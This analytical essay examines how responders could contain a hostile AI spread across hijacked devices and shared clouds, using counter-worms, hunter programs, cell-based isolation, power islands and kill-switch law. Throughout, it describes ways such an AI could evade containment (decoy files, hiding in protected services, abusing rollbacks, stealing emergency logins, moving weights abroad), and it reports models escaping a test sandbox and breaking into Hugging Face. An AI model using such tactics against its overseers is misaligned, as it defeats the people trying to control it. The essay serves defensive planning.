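Suppose copies of the freight company's agent are running on 100,000 hijacked home routers, shop tills and office laptops in dozens of countries. Most owners don't know, and no cloud provider can pause the machines. Even if staff could trace every owner and resolve each case in a ten-minute call, the calls would take nearly 17,000 hours.

Some owners would do nothing anyway. In August 2003, a worm (a program that copies itself from one computer to another) called Blaster infected at least 100,000 Windows computers. Millions of people downloaded Microsoft's removal tool, but a year later Blaster was still trying to spread from more than 200,000 addresses in two months. (Machines change addresses, so fewer computers than that may have been infected.)

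A government might therefore want to release a program that finds the machines the AI has hijacked and acts on them without waiting for their owners. There seems to be no public case of anyone doing this to an AI, so the evidence comes by analogy from worms and police operations against ordinary malware.

### Digital vermin and hunter/killer AI

In his analysis for RAND, Vermeer describes two such programs, both speculative. Digital vermin, an idea he credits to his colleague Edward Geist, would copy themselves onto the machines the AI is using and take up processing power with useless calculations. Hunter/killer AI would look for the hostile AI on each machine and remove it.

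Digital vermin would need to hack well enough to establish themselves on new machines and modify themselves well enough to compete with the hostile AI. Ideally, they would also have a kill switch for use after the crisis. Vermeer thinks the hacking requirement is realistic, because a hostile AI that had spread this far would show that such ability existed. He is less sure that vermin could compete with a powerful AI.

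The vermin would harm every other program on the same machine. Suppose the agent and a clinic's records program each get half of a processor's time. If the vermin start eight more programs and the processor divides its time equally, each program gets a tenth, so the agent and the records program both run at a fifth of their former speed. That could make the records program unusable, while an agent that only has to send a password guess every few seconds might work almost as well as before.

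Vermeer treats the kill switch as optional, partly because the AI might find it and use it. A program that keeps rewriting itself could also lose its switch by accident. If there were 10 million copies and the switch was broken in one out of every million, ten would survive a shutdown. If the survivors doubled every hour, there would be 10 million again in about 20 hours.

A hunter needs the same ability to get into machines as the AI it hunts, and enough skill to beat an opponent that adapts. It must also stay under human control or reliably share human aims. Vermeer doubts that it can be both skilled enough and controlled, because a hunter without the AI's independence may lose to it. The AI can move while a hunter waits for permission to make each deletion, but a hunter that doesn't need permission may repeat a mistake on thousands of machines before its operators learn of it.

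However, a hunter could run on whole data centres, while the AI has to gather computing power from hijacked devices. Vermeer thinks this might make up for the restrictions on the hunter, if skill depends on computing power. He considers programs of these two kinds less destructive and more likely to work than electromagnetic pulses or an internet shutdown, though that is a low standard.

### Welchia, the worm that removed another worm

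A week after Blaster appeared, a second worm called Welchia, or Nachi, began to spread through the same flaw in Windows. It deleted Blaster and tried to install Microsoft's patch for the flaw. It was also supposed to delete itself after a set date.

Whoever wrote Welchia may not have had good intentions. Weaver and Ellis (2006) point out in *White Worms Don't Work* that the worm also opened a back door on the machines it infected. They think its writer had it repair the flaw to keep rivals out.

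Welchia harmed computers that had never had Blaster. The US Navy had updated its antivirus software in time to keep Blaster off its network and was still testing Microsoft's patch when Welchia arrived. Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003) reports that web services almost stopped working on 50,000 of the Navy's PCs. A Navy official said thousands of machines were infected, so most of the 50,000 were probably clean. The worm sent so much traffic in search of new machines to infect that it congested the network they shared.

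(Weaver (2003), in a mailing-list post at the time, passed on a report that three quarters of the network was unusable. The Navy's figure suggests about half, since the network had nearly 97,000 users.)

The repair may have added to the traffic. Time's *Attack Of The World Wide Worms* says that a company's network went down when too many of its PCs downloaded the repair at once. Abreu reported for Reuters that Welchia disrupted Air Canada's check-in system and infected cash machines at two banks. An unknown number of those machines had to shut down.

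Defending against Welchia also did harm. In September 2003, the US State Department lost the use of the system that checks visa applicants against nearly 15 million records of suspected terrorists and criminals. The system was unavailable for nine hours, and consulates could not issue visas without it. The department later said that staff had quarantined its network as a precaution and that Welchia had never infected the system, according to IT World Canada's *State Department visa system disrupted by virus*. CBS News had at first reported that a virus had crippled the system.

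A hunter released against an AI would probably provoke the same reaction. The administrators of a hospital network would see an unknown program breaking into their machines and might disconnect everything, even if the program was harmless and meant to help them.

### Starting late

A counter-worm also has to catch up with its target. Weaver and Ellis simulated a malicious worm spreading among 300,000 vulnerable machines, followed by a protective one that spread equally fast. When the protective worm started after 0.01% of the machines were infected, it saved less than 3% of them in the typical run. When it started after 0.1% or more were infected, it made almost no difference.

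Simple arithmetic gives nearly the same answer. At 0.01%, the malicious worm has 30 machines and the protective worm has one. If both grow at the same rate until no vulnerable machines are left, the protective worm ends up with one machine in 31, or about 3.2%. Even if both started at the same moment, the protective worm would get only half.

Responders could avoid this delay by releasing the counter-worm automatically whenever a detector raised an alarm, but they would then also release it in response to false alarms. The best worm detectors that Weaver and Ellis knew of raised slightly more than one false alarm a day.

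A counter-worm may be unable to remove an AI that is already on a machine, because intruders often repair the flaw they used to get in, and sometimes others, to keep anyone else from taking over the machine. Weaver and Ellis concluded that a counter-worm, which would mostly rely on publicly known flaws, couldn't reliably get into such a machine.

That argument is weaker now that AI models can find new flaws. A hunter backed by a data centre's computing power might find one that the hostile AI had missed. However, its operators would then be sending a previously unknown exploit onto machines that the AI controls. If the AI captured the hunter and worked out how it got in, it could use the same flaw against everyone who hadn't patched it.

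### BrickerBot, which disabled machines to protect others

BrickerBot automatically found cameras, routers and other devices with weak passwords and overwrote their storage, which often ruined them for good. Its anonymous author, who called himself the Janit0r, described this as chemotherapy for the internet, because criminals could otherwise hijack the devices to attack other people. BrickerBot wasn't strictly a worm, because a ruined device can't pass anything on.

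Nobody knows how many devices BrickerBot disabled. Silicon UK reports that the malware's author claimed more than two million by late April 2017, but that a security company could not verify the number. BGD e-GOV CIRT's *BrickerBot Author Retires Claiming to Have Bricked over 10 Million IoTs* gives his final claim of over ten million. The US alert, ICS-CERT's *BrickerBot Permanent Denial-of-Service Attack (Update A)* (2017), gives no count.

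On April 10, 2017, customers of Sierra Tel, a small Californian internet provider, lost internet and telephone service. *US ISP Goes Down as Two Malware Families Go to War* (Dissent, 2017) relays a report that BrickerBot and another malicious program were probably competing for control of the customers' modems. The company ran out of spare modems, and Loeb (2017) reports that the last affected customers waited until April 22 for a replacement. If a defender's program competed with a hostile AI for control of a household's router, the household could lose its connection for just as long, whichever won.

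In July 2017, modems failed across India. Bose, in *Was it BrickerBot*, puts the number at about 60,000 at the state telephone company BSNL, plus 10,000 customers of another provider, MTNL. BSNL, which had a reason to play the number down, gave lower figures. Its chairman said nearly 2,000 (domain-b, *BSNL asks internet users to change password after malware attack*, 2017), and the company later said a few thousand (Zee News, *Contained situation to a large extent*). BrickerBot's author claimed responsibility, but neither provider named a culprit.

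The destruction may not have made BSNL's network safer. In a later article, Loeb (2017) cites a newspaper report that the modems were still vulnerable after technicians reset them. A program that disables a hijacked machine stops the AI there, but the owner also loses the use of the machine, and its replacement may have the same flaw.

### Where a program goes and what it does there

People who release a program can try to limit which machines it reaches or which machines it harms. They can succeed at one and fail at the other.

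Stuxnet, which damaged uranium-enrichment centrifuges at Natanz in Iran, is the best example of a confined effect. The *W32.Stuxnet Dossier*, published by the security company Symantec in 2011, found that the destructive part acted only if the computer controlled a particular Siemens system with at least 33 motor drives from either of two manufacturers, and those drives ran within a certain speed range. Hardly any factory outside Iran's enrichment programme would match that description. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that Stuxnet destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges.

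Stuxnet's spread was hard to confine. It had an end date, and one of its ways of spreading was limited to three new machines per copy, yet by late September 2010 Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, roughly 40% of them outside Iran. Siemens heard of infections at more than a dozen industrial sites but of no damage to their production. The owners still had to find the program, remove it and make sure their equipment was safe.

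NotPetya had neither kind of confinement. Russian military intelligence released it against Ukraine in June 2017, and it made the data on infected computers unreadable. It quickly reached multinational companies through their Ukrainian offices, and apparently had no check on whose machines it was damaging. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs, and put its losses at up to $300 million. When the US Justice Department charged six Russian officers in 2020, it said three victims alone had lost nearly $1 billion. One of the three, a Pennsylvania hospital group, lost the use of important systems, including those for surgery and radiology, for about a week. A former White House official estimated the worldwide damage at $10 billion.

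| Program | Was its spread confined? | Was its effect confined? | Main harm to bystanders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welchia | No, except by an end date | Partly: it deleted one worm, but also opened a back door | Congested networks and precautionary shutdowns |
| BrickerBot | To devices with weak security | No | Ruined devices and lost connections |
| Stuxnet | By limits that proved too loose | Yes, to one kind of industrial plant | The cost of removing it |
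| NotPetya | It started in Ukraine but didn't stay there | No | Billions of dollars in losses and disrupted hospitals |

Limiting what a self-spreading countermeasure does to the machines it reaches prevents the worst harm. If Stuxnet had damaged every industrial system it reached, it might have caused a worldwide disaster. But Welchia caused much of its damage by scanning for more machines to infect, which no limit on what it did to each machine could have prevented. A countermeasure that never deleted a legitimate file could still take down a hospital's network in the same way.

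It is also hard to predict where a self-spreading program will go. Weaver and Ellis discuss a proposal for worms that carry a map of the networks they are allowed to enter. Many private networks use the same internal addresses, so a laptop carried from one office to another could bring such a worm onto a network its developers had never heard of, where it would find addresses that matched its map. A worm with a wrong address in its list can also copy that mistake to every machine it reaches, whereas an ordinary scanning tool with the same mistake disturbs only that address.

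A countermeasure that spreads across borders is more dangerous. Breaking into someone else's computer is a crime in most countries, whatever the intention, and Weaver and Ellis warn that a country might treat a damaging counter-worm as an act of war. A government that released a counter-worm against an AI could end up in a dispute with the countries whose help it needed.

### Removals that a court has authorised

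Police can remove malware from other people's computers without releasing anything that spreads. Infected machines often contact a server for commands. If a court lets the police take over that server, they can reply with a stop command, which only the machines that contact the server receive.

In April 2011, the FBI replaced the server that controlled Coreflood, malware that stole banking passwords, with one that sent each copy a command to stop running. The malware started again whenever a computer restarted, so the server had to keep sending the command. The FBI deleted Coreflood only from computers whose owners had agreed in writing. By June it had done so on about 19,000 computers, and it said that none of their owners had reported side effects.

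In April 2021, the FBI used a warrant to delete hidden access points that intruders had left on hundreds of American mail servers. It acted without the owners' consent and told them afterwards. The Justice Department said that the operation did not repair the flaw the intruders had used or remove any other malware. A server could therefore remain just as exposed, and its owner might wrongly think that the FBI had fixed it.

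The clearest side effect comes from an operation in early 2024 against Russian military hackers who were using hundreds of American routers. The FBI removed the malicious files and changed the routers' settings to block remote management, which also shut out owners who used it legitimately. Owners could undo the change by resetting the router to its factory settings, but if they then kept the default password, the hackers could get back in.

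In January 2025, the Justice Department announced that the FBI had deleted a version of the malware PlugX from 4,258 American computers. The FBI used a delete command that PlugX's makers had built in, after tests showed that the command did not affect the rest of the computer. Sekoia, a French security company, had taken over the address of a server that controlled the malware, and had earlier seen connections from about 2.5 million internet addresses worldwide in six months. An American warrant covers only a small part of such an infection, so French authorities organised removals with other countries.

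These operations seem to have done far less damage than any of the worms. The order went only to machines that had identified themselves, and the FBI had tested its effects beforehand. But the agencies that ran the operations are also the main source of information about their side effects, and an owner whose server failed that week might never have connected the failure to the operation.

A hostile AI would probably not have a built-in delete command, and it might recognise a false order. If its copies used a shared place to exchange messages, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did, investigators who took it over could at least learn where some of the copies were. They would have to act faster than the FBI did in 2021, when its operation began more than five weeks after Microsoft made the flaw public.

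Weaver and Ellis recommend patch management software, which owners install in advance to receive repairs. It reaches only machines whose owners have agreed to it, and it can act faster than a worm because it doesn't have to search for them. They acknowledge that an intruder who already controls a machine can switch the software off. It therefore protects machines the AI hasn't reached well, but it doesn't work well for removing the AI from machines it has reached.

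### A target that changes its appearance

Stuxnet's check for its target worked because an enrichment plant is hard to change, and Iran had no reason to rebuild one to evade a program it didn't know about. The same kind of check is less reliable against an AI, which is made of files it can change in seconds.

A hunter could look for an exact copy of the AI's weights, using a digital fingerprint calculated from the file. This check would almost never match an unrelated file. But the AI could easily give every copy a different fingerprint by changing a single number among the billions in the file, which would leave its behaviour practically the same.

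The hunter could instead match any weights that are similar enough to the AI's. This would catch slightly altered copies, but it would also match legitimate models derived from the same original. If the AI began as a model that anyone can download, thousands of businesses may be running versions adapted to their own work, and a clinic's version might be at least as close to the original as the AI is. A check for weights would also miss any agent that queries a model hosted elsewhere, as the freight company's agent may do.

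The AI can try to plant whatever the hunter looks for on other people's machines. Suppose the AI has 1,000 running copies and plants lookalike files on 9,000 other computers. A hunter that wipes every matching machine would then wipe nine that aren't running the AI for every one that is. The AI would gain even if its pursuers soon noticed the deception, because they would have to stop the hunter while they worked out what had gone wrong.

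People have already tricked antivirus software into attacking harmless files. In 2013, Microsoft's antivirus program began quarantining harmless printer software on customers' computers. The head of Microsoft's antivirus research later told Reuters that somebody had inserted malicious code into a copy of the printer file, which led the program to treat the genuine file as dangerous. He needed about six hours to work this out. A countermeasure that deleted files and spread from machine to machine could do a great deal of damage in that time.

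A hunter that checks what a machine is doing would be harder to fool than one that checks its files, because the AI would have to make an innocent machine behave like an attacker. The hunter could still make the same mistakes as other detectors, such as taking an authorised penetration tester for the AI. It could limit the harm by freezing a suspicious program and leaving a person to delete it, but that person would need a working connection to the machine. An internet shutdown would cut that connection and might also block the order to recall the hunter.

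The hunter could also check for permission as well as for the AI, acting only on machines with a digital signature showing that their owner had agreed in advance. The AI couldn't forge a hospital's consent without the hospital's secret key. It could delete the signature from machines it controlled, and the hunter would then leave them alone, but that is a much safer mistake than wiping a hospital's server. However, the owners whom nobody can reach in an emergency are probably also the least likely to have signed anything beforehand.

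## Ways to keep the damage local, and where they fail

The operators of a self-spreading countermeasure can do little to limit the damage once it starts spreading. Cloud providers and grid operators can do more, because they can divide up their systems in advance. If the freight company's agent can reach only a tenth of a cloud, even a crude strike there may spare the rest.

Companies built most of these divisions to contain ordinary faults and overloads, so the evidence that they would work against a hostile AI is by analogy. Nobody seems to have published a test against an AI trying to get past them.

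### Independent cells

A cell is a complete copy of a service, with its own servers and database, that handles a fixed share of the customers. A router sends each request to the right cell, for example by the customer's account number. AWS's *Reducing the Scope of Impact with Cell-Based Architecture* (2024) compares cells to the watertight compartments of a ship. If a service has ten cells and one fails, 90% of its requests are unaffected.

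An engineer who knows which cell an agent is in could shut down that cell without having to find the agent. She could also move suspicious customers to another cell. AWS recommends keeping a table of exceptions that assigns specific customers to specific cells, partly for quarantine. Moving a customer copies their data, though, so it would also copy anything the agent had hidden there.

Cells concentrate the harm on fewer people. If a service without cells loses one server in twenty, each request might have a 5% chance of failing, and a retry usually works. If a service with 20 cells loses one, a twentieth of its customers lose the service completely. A hospital would prefer the service without cells, unless the problem was about to spread to the other servers.

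An AI can reach more cells by opening more accounts. If the router places accounts at random among ten cells, an AI with three accounts reaches 27% of the service on average. To be in every cell, it would need an average of about 29 accounts with ten cells and about 519 with 100.

Dividing a service into separate copies, called cells, doesn't necessarily take more servers, but small cells lose economies of scale, and staff need special tools to run dozens of them. The cells also share a router, which has to stay simple. If the router needs a complicated service to look up each customer's cell, that service becomes the new weak point, according to AWS's *REL10-BP04 Use bulkhead architectures to limit scope of impact* (2022). Cells that call one another can also fail together.

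AWS did not intend cells to protect against the failure of something they all depend on. If each cell sits in one of three availability zones, losing a zone cuts off service to a third of the customers. Every cell also runs the same software, so a flaw that lets an AI into one probably lets it into the rest.

### Shuffle sharding

When a cell fails, every customer in it loses service. Shuffle sharding avoids this by giving each customer a different combination of servers, which partly overlaps with other customers'. AWS's *Workload isolation using shuffle-sharding* gives an example with eight servers, two of them assigned to each customer.

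Under plain division, the eight servers form four groups of two. A customer that breaks both of its servers, perhaps with a flood of requests, cuts off service for everyone in its group, or a quarter of all customers. With shuffle sharding, there are 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 possible pairs, and only customers with exactly the same pair, 1 in 28 or about 4%, lose both servers. Customers assigned to another 12 pairs lose one server but keep their service if their software tries the other one.

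A hostile AI does much more damage if it has three accounts that together use six different servers, because 15 of the 28 possible server pairs lie entirely within those six.

| Accounts, each on different servers | Servers broken | Customers stopped, plain division | Customers stopped, shuffle sharding | Extra load on each remaining server, shuffle sharding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 25% | 1 in 28 (4%) | 29% |
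| 2 | 4 | 50% | 6 in 28 (21%) | 57% |
| 3 | 6 | 75% | 15 in 28 (54%) | 86% |
| 4 | 8 | All | All | None remain |

(The last column assumes that every pair has the same demand and normally splits it evenly between its two servers.)

Three randomly placed accounts land on six different servers only about 11% of the time, so an AI would need luck or more accounts to reach that many. But shuffle sharding puts extra load on the surviving servers, a real weakness that plain division avoids. When customers lose one server, they move all their requests to their other one, which could also fail if it lacks enough spare capacity. AWS says shuffle sharding usually costs nothing extra, which can be true only if that capacity already exists.

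The protection improves quickly as the number of servers grows. Amazon's DNS service, Route 53, has 2,048 virtual name servers and assigns four to each customer's domain, which allows about 730 billion combinations. If the assignments were random, breaking half of the virtual servers would completely stop only about 6% of domains. Cortex, a monitoring program, also offers the method because one misbehaving customer could otherwise affect all the others, according to its documentation page *Shuffle Sharding*.

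These figures are for virtual servers, though, and one physical machine may run several. An AI that broke into the physical machines could force the engineer to power off many combinations at once.

### Separate clusters for advanced AI

A provider could run its most capable models on clusters that host nothing else. Engineers could then shut down a whole cluster without stopping a hospital's booking system, although customers who use the models would still lose access to them.

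Keeping AI work and ordinary work on separate clusters wastes hardware. Suppose each needs up to 100 servers, but their peaks come at different times, so together they never need more than 150. Separate clusters would need 200, a third more.

A cluster also has to receive software and answer customers, so its operators can rarely remove every connection. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the environment in which OpenAI tested its models in July 2026 had only one route to the internet, a proxy that fetched software packages. The models escaped through a previously unknown flaw in the proxy.

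Separate clusters confine the model, but an agent's harness may run elsewhere. The freight company's three virtual machines would still share a server with the hospital's, even if the model they queried was in a sealed building. The AI cluster might also use the same login service or substation as other customers.

### Control planes that survive the strike

Engineers can't limit a strike if it also cuts them off from their controls. On October 4, 2021, a command issued during routine maintenance disconnected Facebook's data centres from one another. Its DNS servers then withdrew their routes, and Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp were down for about six hours. The engineers' separate emergency network was down too, so they had to go to the data centres in person.

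AWS recommends a design in which servers keep following their last instructions if the control plane fails. This protects customers during an accident, but it also keeps a hostile AI's virtual machines running. Engineers therefore need a second way to send stop commands that doesn't rely on the service they are disabling. It needs its own network connection, name servers, logins and power.

Duplicating all this is expensive and gives an AI another way in. If an AI read the emergency logins, as the agents at OpenAI read a security tool's credentials, it could use the second path against the path's owners.

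### Releasing a strike in stages

If the engineer has written a rule that kills any program resembling the agent, she can try it on one cell before sending it to the others. AWS describes releasing ordinary software to one cell or group of cells at a time and reversing the change at the first sign of failure.

A small first stage may not reveal a fault. If the rule crashes one machine in 1,000, a trial on 100 machines will show no crash about 90% of the time. The engineer needs about 3,000 machines for a 95% chance of seeing at least one crash.

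Each stage also adds delay. With four stages half an hour apart, the last machines receive the rule after 90 minutes, and an AI that doubles every hour has grown 2.8-fold by then. The AI may also learn from the first stage what the rule looks for. Skipping the stages can be worse, as the CrowdStrike and Cloudflare outages showed.

Automatic reversal works only if the machines can still receive instructions, and most of the Windows computers that crashed in 2024 could not. A hostile AI could also abuse automatic reversal by making healthy machines report errors, which might lead the software to withdraw the rule and let the AI start again. Automation could safely stop the next stage from starting while a person decided whether to undo the earlier ones.

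### Power islands

Operators can also design part of a grid to disconnect and run as an island. After the March 2011 earthquake in Japan, one such small island in Sendai supplied a hospital for most of the surrounding grid's outage. An island needs its own generators or batteries, fuel, and controls that balance supply and demand within seconds. Owners pay for these every year and may never use them.

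An island protects its customers from disturbances on the wider grid but makes them more sensitive to those within it. Suppose an island has 100 megawatts of generators running, with enough stored energy to supply that output for four seconds. If responders abruptly disconnect a 25-megawatt data centre, the frequency would initially rise by almost 2 hertz per second, according to the swing equation. A hospital would therefore be better off not sharing an island with a data centre that responders might have to disconnect.

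A region's power grid can separate from its neighbours and still collapse, as Italy's did in the 2003 blackout. Even a stable island doesn't help a clinic whose records are in a data centre outside it.

### Estimating the harm beforehand

An operator can begin with a dependency map, which records what each service needs and who needs it. Contracts, configuration files and records of network traffic show most of these dependencies. The operator then traces them outwards from the part that might be shut down and asks how long each user could manage without it.

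If an outage lasts t hours and a user can cope for b hours, the user's harm is v × (t − b) when t is greater than b and zero otherwise, where v is the harm per hour after the user can no longer cope. The engineer adds this up for everyone on the map. For example, a hospital might manage for two hours with a printed list and a pharmacy for 12 hours with its stock. A three-hour outage would harm the hospital for one hour and the pharmacy not at all. A 20-hour outage would harm the hospital for 18 hours and the pharmacy for eight. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how quickly the service recovers, which backlogs and retries make hard to predict.

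AWS suggests a simpler worksheet for each cell that lists every component, how it could fail, how likely that failure is, and what would reduce the effect.

Maps miss rarely used links. A program that runs once a quarter has about a one in three chance of appearing in a month's traffic records, and a link used only when something else has failed may never appear. Other links exist only in procedures. During one of Google's disaster exercises, staff needed more fuel for generators and couldn't get the purchase approved in the usual way, so an employee offered to pay with a personal credit card.

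Rehearsed shutdowns reveal some hidden dependencies between systems. Google has deliberately taken down Chubby, a service that many of its programs rely on for coordination, in quarters when it had been more reliable than promised. Teams that had come to assume Chubby would never fail discovered their mistake during these planned outages.

A drill can also suggest how many users the map is missing. Suppose the map lists 40 users of a service, and a drill disrupts 30, of whom 24 were on the map. The map lists 80% of those 30. If it lists the same share of all users, there are 40 / 0.8 = 50 of them. The map and the drill together identified 46, so about four are still unknown. The number of unknown users is probably higher, because a link that is hard to map is often hard to trigger in a drill too.

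Controlled fault injection is a smaller test in which engineers slow down or break one component for a small share of requests, watch what else fails, and stop if the damage goes too far. They can't test every combination of failures, because a system with 100 services needs 100 tests to break each one alone, 4,950 to break every pair, and 161,700 to break every group of three.

There are few published results. Facebook regularly tested its systems by moving all user traffic out of whole data centres, and reported in 2018 that the system it tested had helped it recover from more than 100 data-centre outages in just over four years. The figure is the company's own, and there is nothing to compare it with. In the October 2021 outage, Facebook lost the network joining all its data centres, which its drills had never simulated. There seems to be no published comparison of the harm a map predicted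 with the harm a shutdown caused, and no public drill of removing a hostile AI from a shared cloud.

### Deciding in advance who may act

An engineer with a good estimate may still need permission to act. If the AI doubles in size every hour, it will be eight times as large after a three-hour wait for approval, but only about a fifth larger if a plan lets her act after 15 minutes.

A response plan can specify, for each step from throttling to wiping machines, who may order it, what evidence they need, whom they must warn, and when the order expires. But if the AI learns what evidence triggers a shutdown, it could plant that evidence in a rival's or a hospital's account. If it finds a list of services that engineers must not interrupt, it could also hide in those services.

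In the United States, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give the federal government a role. Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI said that its models had broken into Hugging Face. (The draft on Lieu's website is dated July 13, so work on it had begun before the intrusion was public.)

The bill covers AI systems trained with more than $100 million of computing power, at US cloud prices, if the company offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. These companies would have to be able to stop the system from answering, suspend particular accounts, cut off all users, and shut the system down. They would also have to report serious incidents within 15 days.

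After a covered incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order the company to use these powers. Covered incidents include unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage, sabotage of a shutdown, and pursuit of a goal that neither the developer nor the operator intended. The company could be fined up to $20 million a day for defying an order. It could ask for reconsideration, but would have to obey in the meantime. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the company would carry out the order on its own systems, so the department would not get a switch of its own.

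The bill would require the Secretary, when writing the rules, to consider graduated measures, such as throttling a model or moving the services that rely on it to an earlier version. The Secretary would also have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. The section on emergency orders doesn't repeat that duty and requires only that an order be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. The company must notify users where practicable, but only after it receives the order, so a hospital might learn of the shutdown as it happened.

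Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, doubts that the government could use such a law quickly enough to stop an intrusion. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he also warns that companies might meet the legal minimum and stop competing on safety. His first objection is more serious for an agent that spreads within hours, though companies could still use the switch without an order.

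The bill might not have covered the Hugging Face intrusion. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the intrusion began in a test and involved an unreleased model, while the bill excludes incidents in structured testing and applies to systems that companies offer to others. On November 26, 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants it passed before the current Congress ends in early January. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports bipartisan interest in kill switches but says divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

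### Copies hosted elsewhere

A developer's off switch works because every request to the model passes through machines the developer controls. Someone who has copied the weights to other machines can run the model without using the developer's machines. The developer could build a check into the software that runs the model, but whoever controls the new machines can remove the check or use different software.

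In *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), Lieu bases his case for urgency on hacks by closed-weight models, whose developers keep the weights private. A kill switch suits those models as long as the weights stay with the developer. It does little about a model that anyone can download, or about stolen weights on a small hosting company's servers abroad. That company would probably earn too little to fall under the bill, and an American order might not be enforceable against it. Even for a closed model, the switch stops only the model, so the freight company's agent harness keeps running if it can query a second developer's model.

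Somebody then has to act where the copies are. Vermeer's case for local and regional responses depends on governments arranging them before a crisis, because a crisis would leave no time for long negotiations. He also notes that physically disconnecting the internet would require rebuilding parts of it so that they can be disconnected quickly. A country could build this capability into its own exchange points in advance and use it to disconnect one region.

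Vermeer considers local measures likely to be critical but does not analyse whether they would work. They would fail if one country refused to take part and the AI moved there.

### Whether confinement can work

The Hugging Face intrusion gives some reason for optimism. Removing the agents seems to have done little damage beyond one dataset service, even though nobody had confined them. Most of the designs above also make an AI work harder to reach each additional victim, and an ordinary account gives it no way to cross from one cell to another.

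A pessimist would answer that every design leaves something shared, such as a router, a login service, a common piece of software or the engineers' own network. Accidents hit these shared parts only occasionally, but an AI can look for them. The availability zones in the UAE were built so that an accident in one would not affect the others, but they failed together under attack. Perrow's argument implies that the routers, emergency networks and automatic reversals could themselves cause accidents.

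The extent of the damage depends largely on how fast the AI crosses the boundaries compared with how fast people respond. If it starts in one of 100 cells and the number it occupies doubles every hour, engineers who cut it off after three hours have to shut down eight cells. After seven hours, they have to shut down all of them. Hugging Face took about two and a half days to cut off the agents. With a response that slow, dividing the cloud into ten times as many cells would not contain an AI that doubled every hour, because it would delay the AI by only a little over three hours. A boundary that took the AI a week to cross would contain it.

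Where the model's weights are matters just as much. If they are only on the developer's machines, shutting the model off there can stop every agent that relies on it, and the damage falls mainly on the model's other users. If copies are running elsewhere, perfectly isolated cells in one cloud protect that cloud's customers but don't end the attack.

Keeping the damage local also requires spare capacity in clean cells for displaced customers. A provider that has it can strike early and accept some mistakes. Without it, even an accurate strike may overload the remaining cells, and the hospital's best protection is a printed booking list that covers more days than the outage lasts.
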